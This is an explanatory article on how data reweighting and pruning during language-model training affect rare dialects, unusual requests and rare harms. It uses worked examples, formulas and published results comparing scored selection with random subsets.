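# What data reweighting and pruning do to a language model's behaviour on rare users and unusual cases

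## What are reweighting and pruning, and which users and cases count as rare?

Data reweighting and data pruning are methods for controlling how much each training example affects a machine-learning model. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes those numbers until the model predicts its training text well. Some text helps more than other text. Developers therefore give each example a utility score, a number that estimates how much the example helps training. Reweighting makes high scorers count for more and low scorers for less. Data pruning deletes the low scorers. (Engineers also use "pruning" for the removal of a network's parameters, which is a separate subject.)

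If examples of a dialect, an odd legal question or an uncommon kind of abuse tend to score low, selection makes them even scarcer, and the average test result may hardly change.

### The stages of training and what one example looks like

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes how selection happens at every stage of training. What is selected differs from stage to stage. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data as well as the models.

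In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web, books, papers and code. Each training example is a stretch of a document. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report using up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. They used automatic classifiers to sort web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, then set how often each tier would appear. In one of their sampling curves, the lowest-quality 40% of the text is dropped and the highest-quality 5% appears seven times.

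Instruction tuning comes next. Each training example pairs a request with a good response, such as a question about a Python function with a worked answer, and the model learns to produce the response. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on about 2.27 million such examples.

In preference training, each example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. The usual method is Direct Preference Optimization. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this method raises the relative likelihood of the preferred response while keeping the model close to a reference copy of itself. The mark may come from a person or from a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to score responses. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes both approaches, and a third for safety that marks a refusal as better and the model's earlier answer as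 worse. Preference datasets are smaller, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports about 260,000 pairs in the set for Olmo 3's Instruct models.

Reinforcement learning needs only a prompt and a way to grade the model's responses. In *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes five responses to a maths, logic or science prompt, and a program checks each one. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the group contains no contrast to learn from, so a common filter drops it. *DataFlex-RL* tests a strict version that keeps a prompt only when the share of correct responses is above 0.2 and below 0.8, meaning two or three of the five.

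Alignment data here means all the data used after pretraining to shape how the model behaves: instruction pairs, preference comparisons, safety examples and reinforcement-learning prompts.

### The weighted loss

For each example i, the loss ℓᵢ measures how badly the model does on it. Training lowers the weighted sum

L = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight. Reweighting lets the weights differ, and pruning is the case wᵢ = 0: the example adds nothing to the sum, so the model never adjusts to it. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, show that choosing a mixture of sources fits the same formula, with one shared weight for all the examples from a source. Repetition fits too. Seven copies of a document amount to a weight of seven, and a developer can get a similar effect by drawing the document seven times as often.

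Pruning and reweighting differ in practice in ways that the formula doesn't show. Deleting an example before training saves the computation needed to process it, whereas a down-weighted example still has to pass through the model. Deletion also shortens training unless the developer makes extra passes over the remaining data, so a pruned run and a full run often differ in length as well as in data.

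The formula doesn't favour common examples over rare ones, so the effect on rare examples depends on where the weights come from. LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model, was trained on a tiny set of questions about system prompts repeated eight times, but on just 1,500 of the 12,659 chunks from one large synthetic source. Statisticians have long made small groups count for more by using importance weighting, which weights examples so that a sample from one distribution can stand in for another.

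### Four families of utility score

Quality scores rate an example by its own properties, such as how closely it resembles text that developers already consider good. Difficulty scores measure how poorly a model predicts the example, or how much that prediction changes during training. Influence scores estimate how much training on the example would improve results on a chosen target. Agreement scores measure whether separate judgements of the same example match, such as two annotators' choices of the better response. Each type of score can count against rare examples, for a different reason.

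The labels are imprecise. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) point out in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* that "data quality" is often underspecified. Of the simple measures they tried, the share of an example taken up by the answer best predicted usefulness. Some scores fit more than one family. *P²-DPO* (2026) filters preference pairs by the gap between the probabilities that a reference model assigns to the two responses, keeping the central 95%. That gap reflects how strongly the model already prefers one response, and the paper also treats it as a measure of difficulty.

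Two reasonable scores can also select quite different data. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, ranked two instruction datasets once by difficulty and once by influence. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 10% of their examples in one dataset and 14% in the other. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%.

### Why developers select

The most obvious reason to select data is cost. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most pretraining sets, held around 250 billion pages by 2023, and few developers can train on all of it. Albalak and colleagues list other aims, including keeping test questions out of the training data and reducing toxic output. Developers also select data because training on a smaller set sometimes produces a better model.

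Han and Huang recently pruned two public instruction datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. They scored each example by placing it in front of related tasks as a demonstration and measuring how much better the model then predicted the reference answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the top-scoring 10%, skipping near-duplicates, and used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the answers with those of the same models trained on everything. Their "winning score" is one plus the margin of wins over losses as a fraction of the test prompts, so training on the full data scores 1.00 by definition. The models trained on the selected 10% scored between 1.17 and 1.31. They also did better on most of the standard benchmarks, but with Llama and WizardLM, accuracy on grade-school maths was 55.4% from the full data and 52.8% from the selected 10%.

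Selecting examples by influence scores for a particular skill has reduced training data by similar amounts. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites LESS, a gradient-based method from 2024, as matching the performance of full-dataset training with 5% of the data.

In pretraining, the case for filtering looks weaker as computing budgets grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes over the data. The researchers estimate that for the whole 240-trillion-token pool, unfiltered data could overtake filtered data at around 10³⁰ operations. That is well beyond current training runs, so filtering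 looks like a response to limits on compute that still apply.

### Rare people, rare requests, rare harms

Most kinds of example in a large dataset are uncommon, but together these uncommon kinds, called the long tail, make up a notable share of the data. A rare group is any set of users or cases with a small share of the training data. The term "rare" covers three situations that call for different evidence.

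Some users are rare in the data because they write in a minority language or dialect, or because they want something from a model that most annotators do not, such as blunt two-line answers where the majority likes long and friendly ones. This kind of rarity affects a person's questions on every topic, so a model that handles a dialect badly does so whether the question is about cooking or tax. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists the severe underrepresentation of low-resource languages as one of the persistent defects of web data.

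A request can be rare no matter who makes it. A speaker of standard English may ask for a contract clause under an obscure statute, or for an answer that meets four constraints that rarely occur together. Wu notes that instruction datasets tend to overrepresent popular tasks and neglect complex formats.

Rare harms are situations that seldom come up but where a bad response does damage, such as an unfamiliar type of scam or an uncommon sign of a medical emergency. A category with ten examples in a million may matter more than one with ten thousand, yet losing the smaller category would barely change an average over all test prompts. The three situations also overlap, since a person can report an unusual emergency in a minority language.

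The instruction data for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, for example, contain 2.27 million prompts. About 4% come from a multilingual collection and about 4% from three safety collections, and these shares are divided further by language or by type of harm. Under 4% come from real conversations in WildChat, a public log of chatbot use, while a third come from a single source of maths problems.

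Shares like these are a poor guide to how common something is in the world. A dataset can contain little text in a language with a hundred million speakers and a lot of competition maths. It helps to distinguish three quantities: a group's share of the users or cases the model will handle, its share of the data before selection, and its share afterwards. Selection causes only the change from the second to the third. If people in some group seldom publish online, the scoring rule did not cause the resulting shortage of text, and changing the rule cannot supply text that does not exist.

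However, whether data counts as pruned or as missing from the start depends on which version of the dataset one starts with. The English-language filter that Mohri and colleagues tested keeps 28.2% of their Common Crawl sample. Ettinger and colleagues kept only English documents when they built Olmo 3's collection of scientific PDFs. A researcher who starts with the finished dataset will record other languages as missing from the start, even though an earlier filter removed them.

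### The comparison that answers the question

The question is whether training on a scored subset makes the model behave worse on rare groups than training on a random subset of the same size does.

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 examples, 100 of them in some dialect, and a developer keeps 1,000. A random draw would keep about 10 of the dialect examples, so their retention rate, the fraction kept, would be about 10%, the same as for the rest of the pool. If the developer selects by a utility score instead and keeps only 2, the dialect's share falls from 1% to 0.2%. Of the 98 dialect examples lost, 90 are due to the smaller dataset and 8 to the score. If a different score keeps 30, the dialect's share triples, even though 70 of its examples are lost. Comparing the number of dialect examples only with the full data would count both scores as losses for the dialect.

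The same split applies to a model's results:

scored − full = (scored − random) + (random − full)

The first bracket is the effect of which examples the developer kept, and the second is the effect of keeping fewer. A study that reports only the left-hand side doesn't separate these effects, and the second can be positive or negative. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports all the figures needed to calculate both, for subsets of 10,000 examples from three instruction pools. SelectIT is an earlier method that rates examples using the model's own uncertainty. ADG, the paper's own method, favours instructions that the model answers in widely differing ways and selects from across 1,000 topic clusters. The numbers are average benchmark scores.

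| Model | Pool | Full data | Random | SelectIT | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca-GPT4 | 64.02 | 66.76 | 65.52 | 69.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WizardLM | 63.30 | 64.74 | 63.71 | 67.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoT | 59.42 | 60.13 | 59.96 | 62.71 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.15 | 46.06 | 45.36 | 50.85 |
| LLaMA3-8B | WizardLM | 49.55 | 48.03 | 45.37 | 51.73 |
| LLaMA3-8B | CoT | 40.22 | 38.65 | 36.91 | 45.11 |

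On Qwen, SelectIT does better than the full data but worse than a random subset in every pool. Its 1.50-point gain over the full data on Alpaca-GPT4 combines a 2.74-point gain from training on less data with a 1.24-point loss from selecting by score. Someone who compared SelectIT only with the full data would credit it with an improvement that its score reduced. On LLaMA3, the random subsets do worse than the full data, so training on less data lowers performance there. ADG beats both the full data and the random subsets throughout, which shows that selecting by score can improve results.

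Han and Huang's main comparisons for their 10% result include no random subset. They did include one in a smaller medical test with 30% of the data. On a set of medical exam questions, Llama reached 46.0% with their selection, 44.2% with the full data and 29.5% with the random subset. Selecting by their score therefore worked better than selecting at random in that test. It may well have done so in the main comparisons too, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

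Elsewhere, random selection has been hard to beat. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tried five difficulty scores on three question-answering datasets, and random subsets often matched or beat the subsets those scores selected. They attribute this to coverage, meaning how much of the full data's variety a subset represents. Random subsets had the best coverage in every setting. On Tülu 3, a much more varied instruction set, a method that deliberately spread its choices beat random selection on most tests. *H-MSAE* (2026), another coverage-based method, also beat both random selection and the full set there, using 50,000 of 939,000 examples. In reinforcement learning, Liang and colleagues ran eight selection and reweighting methods with 12 random seeds each and found that none clearly improved on uniform sampling.

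A random baseline reproduces whatever imbalance the pool already had, so a method can match it and still serve a group poorly. A single random draw is also unreliable for very small groups. If a group has 20 examples and the developer keeps a tenth of the pool, there is about a 12% chance that the subset contains none of them. The baseline therefore has to be an average over several draws. It also has to be measured on the group in question. The scores in the table come from tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding, so a method could have the highest score in every row and still do worse than random selection for speakers of a dialect.

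## Why would a usefulness score remove rare examples?

A usefulness score can remove rare examples without referring to a dialect, a preference or a type of harm. Every score compares an example with a target set, a reference text, a model's predictions or other people's labels. Rare examples tend to differ from all of these, and that difference can lower or raise their rank, depending on the score.

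### Influence scores

Developers estimate influence from gradients. The gradient of an example's loss, ∇ℓ(x), is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step on x moves the parameters θ a short way against the gradient, to θ − η∇ℓ(x), where η is the learning rate. For a short enough step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss on the chosen target set:

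L_target(θ − η∇ℓ(x)) ≈ L_target(θ) − η⟨∇L_target, ∇ℓ(x)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The example's utility is the amount by which the target loss falls:

u(x) ≈ η⟨∇L_target, ∇ℓ(x)⟩

An example scores high if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the target loss.

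Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, turned this formula into a method for selecting instruction data. They train briefly on a random 5% of the pool, compute gradients at several points in that run, compress them and add up the scores. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) still uses LESS scores to measure how similar a candidate is to the target. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, apply the same first-order formula to pretraining, including multilingual pretraining, and update the scores as the model learns. Their selector keeps between 1/64 and half of the text it scores.

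A small example shows what the formula does to a rare group. Suppose 95% of the target set comes from a majority group and 5% from a rare one. Each group has a typical gradient of length 1. The cosine between the two gradients is only 0.1, so training on one group barely helps the other, as can happen with pairs of dialects. The target gradient is the weighted average of the two group gradients. Leaving out η, which multiplies every score equally, the scores are:

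majority example: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955

rare example: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

If a pool has 950 majority examples and 50 rare ones, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap of 0.81 between the groups is about eight standard deviations. A developer who keeps the top-scoring half gets 500 majority examples and no rare ones. A random half would contain about 25 rare ones.

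The developer's average results would still improve. At the start of training, an average step on the selected half lowers the target loss by about 1.03, compared with 0.91 for a random half. But a step on a typical majority example lowers the rare group's loss by only 0.100, which is 31% less than the 0.145 from an average step on the random half.

With a target split evenly between the groups, both score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and selection keeps about half of each. In general, the gap between the groups' scores is (1 − 2p)(1 − c), where p is the rare group's share of the target and c is the cosine. The gap does not depend on the group's share of the pool, so a group that supplied half of the pool would be removed just as completely if it made up 5% of the target. More overlap between the groups weakens the effect. With a cosine of 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.09 and selection keeps roughly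 10 of the 50 rare examples.

The example also assumes that the gradients are equally long, which may not be true. A model tends to have longer gradients on examples it predicts poorly, and these often include rare ones. If the rare gradients were more than about three and a half times as long as the majority ones, the ranking would reverse. Majority gradients also shrink as the model learns the majority's examples, so the rare group could start to score higher later in training if the developer keeps updating the scores, but not if the developer computes them only once, early on.

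LESS removes most of this possible advantage as a side effect of correcting a bias towards short responses. Xia and colleagues found that short responses have larger gradients and were being selected over long ones, so they replaced the inner product with the cosine, which ignores the gradient's size. Fan and Jaggi keep the gradient's size, but to save computation they predict each document's score with a simple linear model, trained only on documents that the main model has just trained on. If a rare kind of document drops out of the selection, the linear model gets no new measurements of it and has to extrapolate from other documents.

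The obvious remedy is to give rare groups more weight in the target. Xia and colleagues partly do this by dividing the target into subtasks and using an example's highest score on any subtask, rather than its average. One of their targets contains a single example in each of nine languages, so a language can influence which data is selected without making up a large share of the target. But a group benefits from this method only if someone has created a subtask for it.

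Including equal numbers of examples in the target doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, took the same number of target examples from each of seven tests and still found that some tests produced much larger influence scores than others. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, attracted the most selected examples, but they didn't improve its result. With 10% of the pool, LESS scored 64.7 on MMLU, while a random subset scored 64.9. LESS also did worse than random on a logic test, by 62.0 to 65.0, but better on following instructions, by 19.3 to 17.8. The study compared skills, not groups of people, but the tie at 0.55 in the worked example depends on both groups producing scores on the same scale.

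### Quality scores

In pretraining, the usual way to score quality is to train a classifier to tell a small trusted collection from the general pool, then keep the documents that the classifier rates as most like the trusted ones. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))

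where p_ref and p_pool are the document's probabilities under the reference collection and the pool. Ranking by this score is the same as ranking by the ratio p_ref/p_pool.

A document can therefore be rare and still score well. Suppose posts in some dialect make up 1% of the pool and 0.1% of the reference. The ratio of reference share to pool share is 0.1, and a typical post scores 0.09, while text with equal shares in both scores 0.5. If the posts made up 2% of the reference, they would score 0.67 and selection would increase their share. The outcome depends on what the developers chose as the reference. LLaMA's developers used Wikipedia, and PaLM's used Wikipedia and books. A dialect that people write mainly in messages and casual posts would be scarce in both kinds of text.

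Filtering can make a model worse at predicting even text that is in the reference. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strictly filtered text. Accuracy on a school science test generally rose, but for most reference collections, loss on the collection itself eventually rose too. When they split one collection into tenths by score, stricter filtering kept lowering the loss on the top tenth but sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. The bottom tenth contains the documents that most resemble ordinary web text, so this isn't evidence of harm to unusual writing, but it does show that a benchmark score can improve while the model gets worse at predicting part of the text that developers chose as a model of quality.

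Other quality scores come from a language model that rates each example. The standard it applies depends on its training and the wording of its instructions, and is harder to inspect. A model instructed to reward correct English might treat dialect grammar as a mistake. Du, Song and colleagues (2025) left such methods out of their comparison in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, partly because the methods often work as black boxes.

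### Difficulty scores

Some developers use difficulty scores to keep the hardest examples, because a model gains little from training on text it already predicts well. Others, especially in pretraining, use them to discard text that is very hard to predict, because much of it is garbled.

Discarding the text that is hardest to predict is dangerous for rare groups, since a small model trained on a mostly English corpus will predict other languages badly. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, using a substitute for a model's predictions that takes less compute. Their filter averages how common a document's tokens are in the corpus and discards documents whose average is far from the median. They mixed Chinese Wikipedia into an English corpus and set the filter to discard the most extreme 10% of documents. When the Chinese text was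 1% of the size of the English text, the filter discarded nearly all of it. When the same kind of Chinese text was over 20% of the size of the English text, the filter discarded about 10% of it, no more than random deletion would.

Seo and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They argue that a model can't learn Chinese from a handful of documents, so Chinese text is noise unless there is enough of it to learn from. This argument works for their corpus of about 6 billion tokens. But a model's ability to learn a language depends on the amount of text in that language, while the filter responds to its share of the corpus. A language that made up one per cent of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3 would have 59 billion tokens, nine times their entire corpus.

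The same researchers also compared filters with a random subset of equal size, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where guessing scores zero, the random subset averaged 5.78 across 20 tests, and a filter based on a small model's predictions averaged 8.22. On tests of code, arithmetic and other symbolic problems, the random subset scored 13.22, the researchers' own filter 11.13, and the small-model filter 7.91. They suggest that the filters removed small but useful portions of mathematical and programming text. They didn't trace which documents caused the drop, but the result fits the prediction that filtering out unusual text raises the average score but weakens particular abilities.

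Keeping the hardest examples preserves more of the rare ones, but also more of the mislabelled ones, because both have high loss. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, made an image dataset in which 20 classes kept all their examples and 80 classes kept only 6%. Methods that chose images with high loss or large gradients picked more from the rare classes than random selection did. When the researchers gave 10% of the images wrong labels in another test, the same methods picked far more of the mislabelled images than random selection did.

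Their solution was to subtract the part of the loss that training apparently can't remove. They train a second, often smaller model on a holdout set, which is data kept apart from the main training set. The score is then

reducible loss = (current model's loss on x) − (holdout model's loss on x)

At each step they draw a large random batch and train on the tenth of it with the highest reducible loss. Invented numbers show how the score works:

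| Example | Current loss | Holdout model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, already learned | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Common, not yet learned | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Wrong label | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Rare, with few similar examples in the holdout set | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Rare, with many similar examples in the holdout set | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The score correctly filters out the example with the wrong label, since no amount of good data would make that label predictable. It also filters out the first of the two rare examples, although the main model could learn it. The holdout model predicts that example badly because it was trained on too few like it, so "unlearnable" here means only that this holdout model failed to learn it.

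Mindermann and colleagues intended their usefulness score, reducible loss, to give rare examples less priority. If the aim is to lower the average loss, an example from a sparse region of the data helps with fewer future cases. In their test with 80 rare classes, selecting by reducible loss picked somewhat fewer rare images than random selection did. They say in their ethics statement that the method might favour rare groups, because models learn majority groups sooner, or neglect them, because rare groups have less effect on the holdout loss. They also suggest that an unbiased holdout set could make the method treat all groups as equally important, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

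This score's importance for language models is uncertain. On a large set of clothing photographs, training with it reached a given accuracy in a small fraction of the usual steps. *No Train No Gain* (2023) later tested it on language models, and Fan and Jaggi report that the gains from such methods largely vanished once the computation needed for scoring was included. The subtraction still matters as an idea because it is a direct attempt to separate hard examples from bad ones, and it can misclassify rare examples for lack of data.

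A developer also can't assume that a method designed to keep difficult examples does so. Du and colleagues compared several such methods and found that they selected very different subsets. Some were more likely to select examples that the model classified correctly by a wide margin.

### Agreement scores and the confusion of rare with wrong

Agreement scores are based on the reasonable assumption that if several people label similar examples and one of them gives a different answer, that person may have made a mistake. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a survey of methods for finding such mistakes, describes one group that flags an example when its label is rarer than the labels on similar text. Another group flags one when a trained model confidently predicts a different label.

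Suppose that 95% of annotators prefer long answers, 5% prefer short ones, and everyone clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. Votes for short answers then come equally from majority annotators who misclick (0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of all votes) and minority annotators who click correctly (0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%), so half of these votes are errors. If the developer deletes every vote for a short answer, the minority loses 95% of its votes and keeps only its misclicks, which favour long answers.

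No threshold on the vote count would separate the two halves, because the votes are identical. Separating them requires other information, such as the annotator's reasons or repeated choices by the same person. *VariErr NLI* (2024) introduced a dataset for distinguishing errors from legitimate disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another. The paper started from the premise that researchers had no theory or reliable procedure for doing this.

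The same confusion occurs outside preference data. *TailedCore* (2025) concerns software that learns what normal products look like from photographs, some of which show undetected defects. A method that removed suspected defects from the training data also removed most of the information about product types with only a few photographs. A method that selected images for variety kept those types but also kept the defects. *TailedCore* identifies the rare types first and handles them separately. This is possible when whole images of a type resemble one another and a defect affects only a small area, but text has no equally convenient clue for telling rare examples from faulty ones.

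### Why a single example can matter

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued on theoretical grounds that rare examples contribute a great deal to a model's accuracy. If so, deleting them along with the errors could make the model less accurate. Feldman wanted to explain why successful classifiers memorise their training data, including odd examples and apparent mistakes, when textbook theory treats this as overfitting.

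In his model, each class consists of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species seen from many angles. The classifier can't reliably label a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example. In a dataset of n examples with a long tail, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of around 1/n, so more cases will turn up later and memorising the one example helps the classifier label them. Others are so rare that memorising them is useless. A single example isn't enough to tell which kind of subpopulation it came from, so the classifier has to memorise both kinds to benefit from the first.

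Feldman expressed the cost of not doing so as an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is, in effect, the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. He calculated the added error for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimal rate, which is about 15% with ten classes.

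Feldman was writing about models that fail to memorise, but pruning has the same effect, since a model can't memorise an example it never sees. His argument also suggests that an apparent mistake is safe to prune if it has many similar neighbours, because the classifier can infer the correct label from them. If an example has no similar neighbours, its label is the only evidence about that subpopulation and is worth keeping as long as it is more likely right than wrong.

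Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They defined an example's memorisation score as the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. To estimate these scores, they trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets and compared the models trained with each example to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points, so 0.8 points of the drop came from which examples were removed and the rest from having fewer. The memorised examples improved accuracy more than average examples did, even though they included mislabelled images.

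A second experiment, on a smaller collection called CIFAR-100, shows where such losses fall. The researchers looked for memorised training images that each raised the accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those 888 depended on just one training image. They then removed all the training images in the pairs:

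| CIFAR-100 accuracy | Full training set | Influential images removed |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 affected test images | 72.14% | 45.38% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would see that accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Nearly all of that loss came from fewer than 9% of the test images, on which accuracy fell by 27 points.

These figures somewhat overstate the case for rare examples. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates, such as two photographs from one session, though they made up less than a fifth of the total. Feldman and Zhang also chose the 888 images because they were sensitive to single training images, so we should expect a large drop on them. The affected images were visual oddities, not pictures of a particular group of people. The researchers infer that under-represented groups would suffer more from reduced memorisation,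 but they didn't measure this in the experiment.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends it to combinations of rare features, arguing that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle cases absent from its training data. If so, deleting a rare example does more harm than the original theory implies. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) is more cautious about whether results from such theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets.

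The theory probably fits some kinds of rarity better than others for language models. It assumes that nothing else in the data helps with the rare case. This is nearly true of an obscure statute, whose contents a model can't work out from other laws. It is less true of a dialect that shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with the standard language, because training on the standard language helps somewhat with the dialect.

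### How a loss can compound

So far the pool has been fixed. If a developer retrains on data from the system's own users, a group that the model serves badly may also supply less data next time. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this process with an update rule for the expected number of users in each group k:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

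Here λₖ(t) is the group's expected number of users in round t, Rₖ(t) is its average loss under the current model, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and bₖ is the number of new arrivals. The group's share of the next training set is λₖ(t+1) divided by the total over all groups.

Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users a round, and users leave in proportion to the error rate, so that ν(R) = 1 − R. A group with a constant 5% error rate levels off at 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 users. A group with a 50% error rate levels off at 2,000, or 9% of the total, even though the same number of people from each group tried the system. Hashimoto and colleagues didn't include data selection. If we add a utility score that keeps the smaller group's examples at half the rate of the larger group's, the smaller group's share of the training data falls from 9% to about 5%. The next model would probably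 serve that group worse, and more of its users would leave.

This process can begin even when the groups are equal. In one simulation, two groups started with the same number of users and similar, high accuracy. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly less data, and the model shifted towards the other group, which supplied almost all the data after 500 rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that an equal balance is unstable whenever improving the model for one group harms the other enough, relative to how strongly users react to errors. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) analysed similar dynamics for repeated decisions about two groups.

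They also trained simple autocomplete systems on tweets, with between 10% and 90% of the tweets in African-American English, and asked 1,000 crowd-workers for feedback after they used the systems to retype tweets in that dialect or in standard American English. They fitted the simulation to the answers and compared ordinary training with a method that gives more weight to examples with high loss. The weighted method raised the estimated share of African-American English users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, and slightly lowered the share for standard English. The departures were hypothetical, since the workers only said whether they would keep using the system. The feedback loop also applies only where developers train on their users' data, and most web text used in pretraining does not come from those users.

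The researchers noted a familiar problem with giving more weight to high-loss examples. This weighting reverses the usual statistical advice to discount outliers, and someone could plant bad data made to look like a neglected minority.

### Which scores should help and which should harm

These mechanisms lead to different predictions about how many rare examples survive, compared with a random subset of the same size:

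| Score | Prediction for rare examples | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with most annotators | Fewer survive | How often rare labels are genuine |
| Filters that discard hard-to-predict or atypical text | Fewer survive | The group's share of the pool |
| Influence on a target dominated by the majority | Fewer survive | Overlap between the groups' gradients |
| High loss or large gradients | More survive, along with more errors | How noisy the pool is |
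| Influence on a balanced target | Either | Whether the groups' scores are on the same scale |
| Quality classifier or judge | Either | The group's share of the reference, or the judge's standards |
| Reducible loss | Either | How well the holdout set covers the group |

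## What happens to the weakest groups when image data are pruned?

By the reasoning above, pruning by difficulty score should keep more rare examples, and more errors, than random pruning does. Researchers can test this most easily on images, because standard collections label every picture with its class, and some also label the background or the people shown. The tests suggest that pruning by score can keep more of a weak group's images than random pruning would and still produce a model that recognises the group less well.

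### Whole classes can disappear while the average holds up

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared five pruning methods with random selection on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. EL2N measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct label early in training. GraNd measures the size of an example's gradient. Forgetting counts how often the model goes from classifying an image correctly to getting it wrong. Dynamic Uncertainty measures how much the probability of the correct label fluctuates during training. CoreSet picks images that are spread out across the dataset, regardless of difficulty.

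Models trained on data pruned by Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but they did very badly on their worst class. When the method kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it deleted some classes entirely, while random pruning would have left about 50 of the 500 images in each class. A classifier trained without any images of a class scores 0% on it, but because CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, each missing class lowers the average by at most one percentage point.

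The method pruned most heavily from the classes that a model trained on all the data recognised worst. A likely reason is that the model never learned those classes well during scoring. If the probability of the correct label stays low throughout, it fluctuates little, so the image looks uninformative.

EL2N, GraNd and Forgetting removed more images from the easy classes, as the theory predicts. Whether this helped the weakest class depended on how much data they removed. The table gives worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100, with average accuracy in brackets. Training on the full dataset gives 35.8% (70.0%). The last column shows the researchers' own method, also called DRoP.

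| Images kept | Random | GraNd | Forgetting | DRoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33.0 (68.2) | 39.0 (69.3) | 33.3 (69.4) | 40.3 (68.0) |
| 50% | 30.1 (64.8) | 31.7 (58.5) | 34.0 (65.2) | 45.3 (63.7) |
| 30% | 24.7 (59.1) | 12.3 (40.4) | 26.3 (56.1) | 34.3 (57.2) |

Training on the 80% of images selected by GraNd gives higher worst-class accuracy than training on a random 80% or on the full data. With the 30% selected by GraNd, worst-class accuracy is 23.5 points below the full-data result. A random 30% lowers it by 11.1 points, so the other 12.4 points come from how GraNd selects images. On TinyImageNet, worst-class accuracy falls from 17.8% with the full data to 8.7% with a random 30%, and to 1.0% with the 30% selected by either GraNd or Forgetting.

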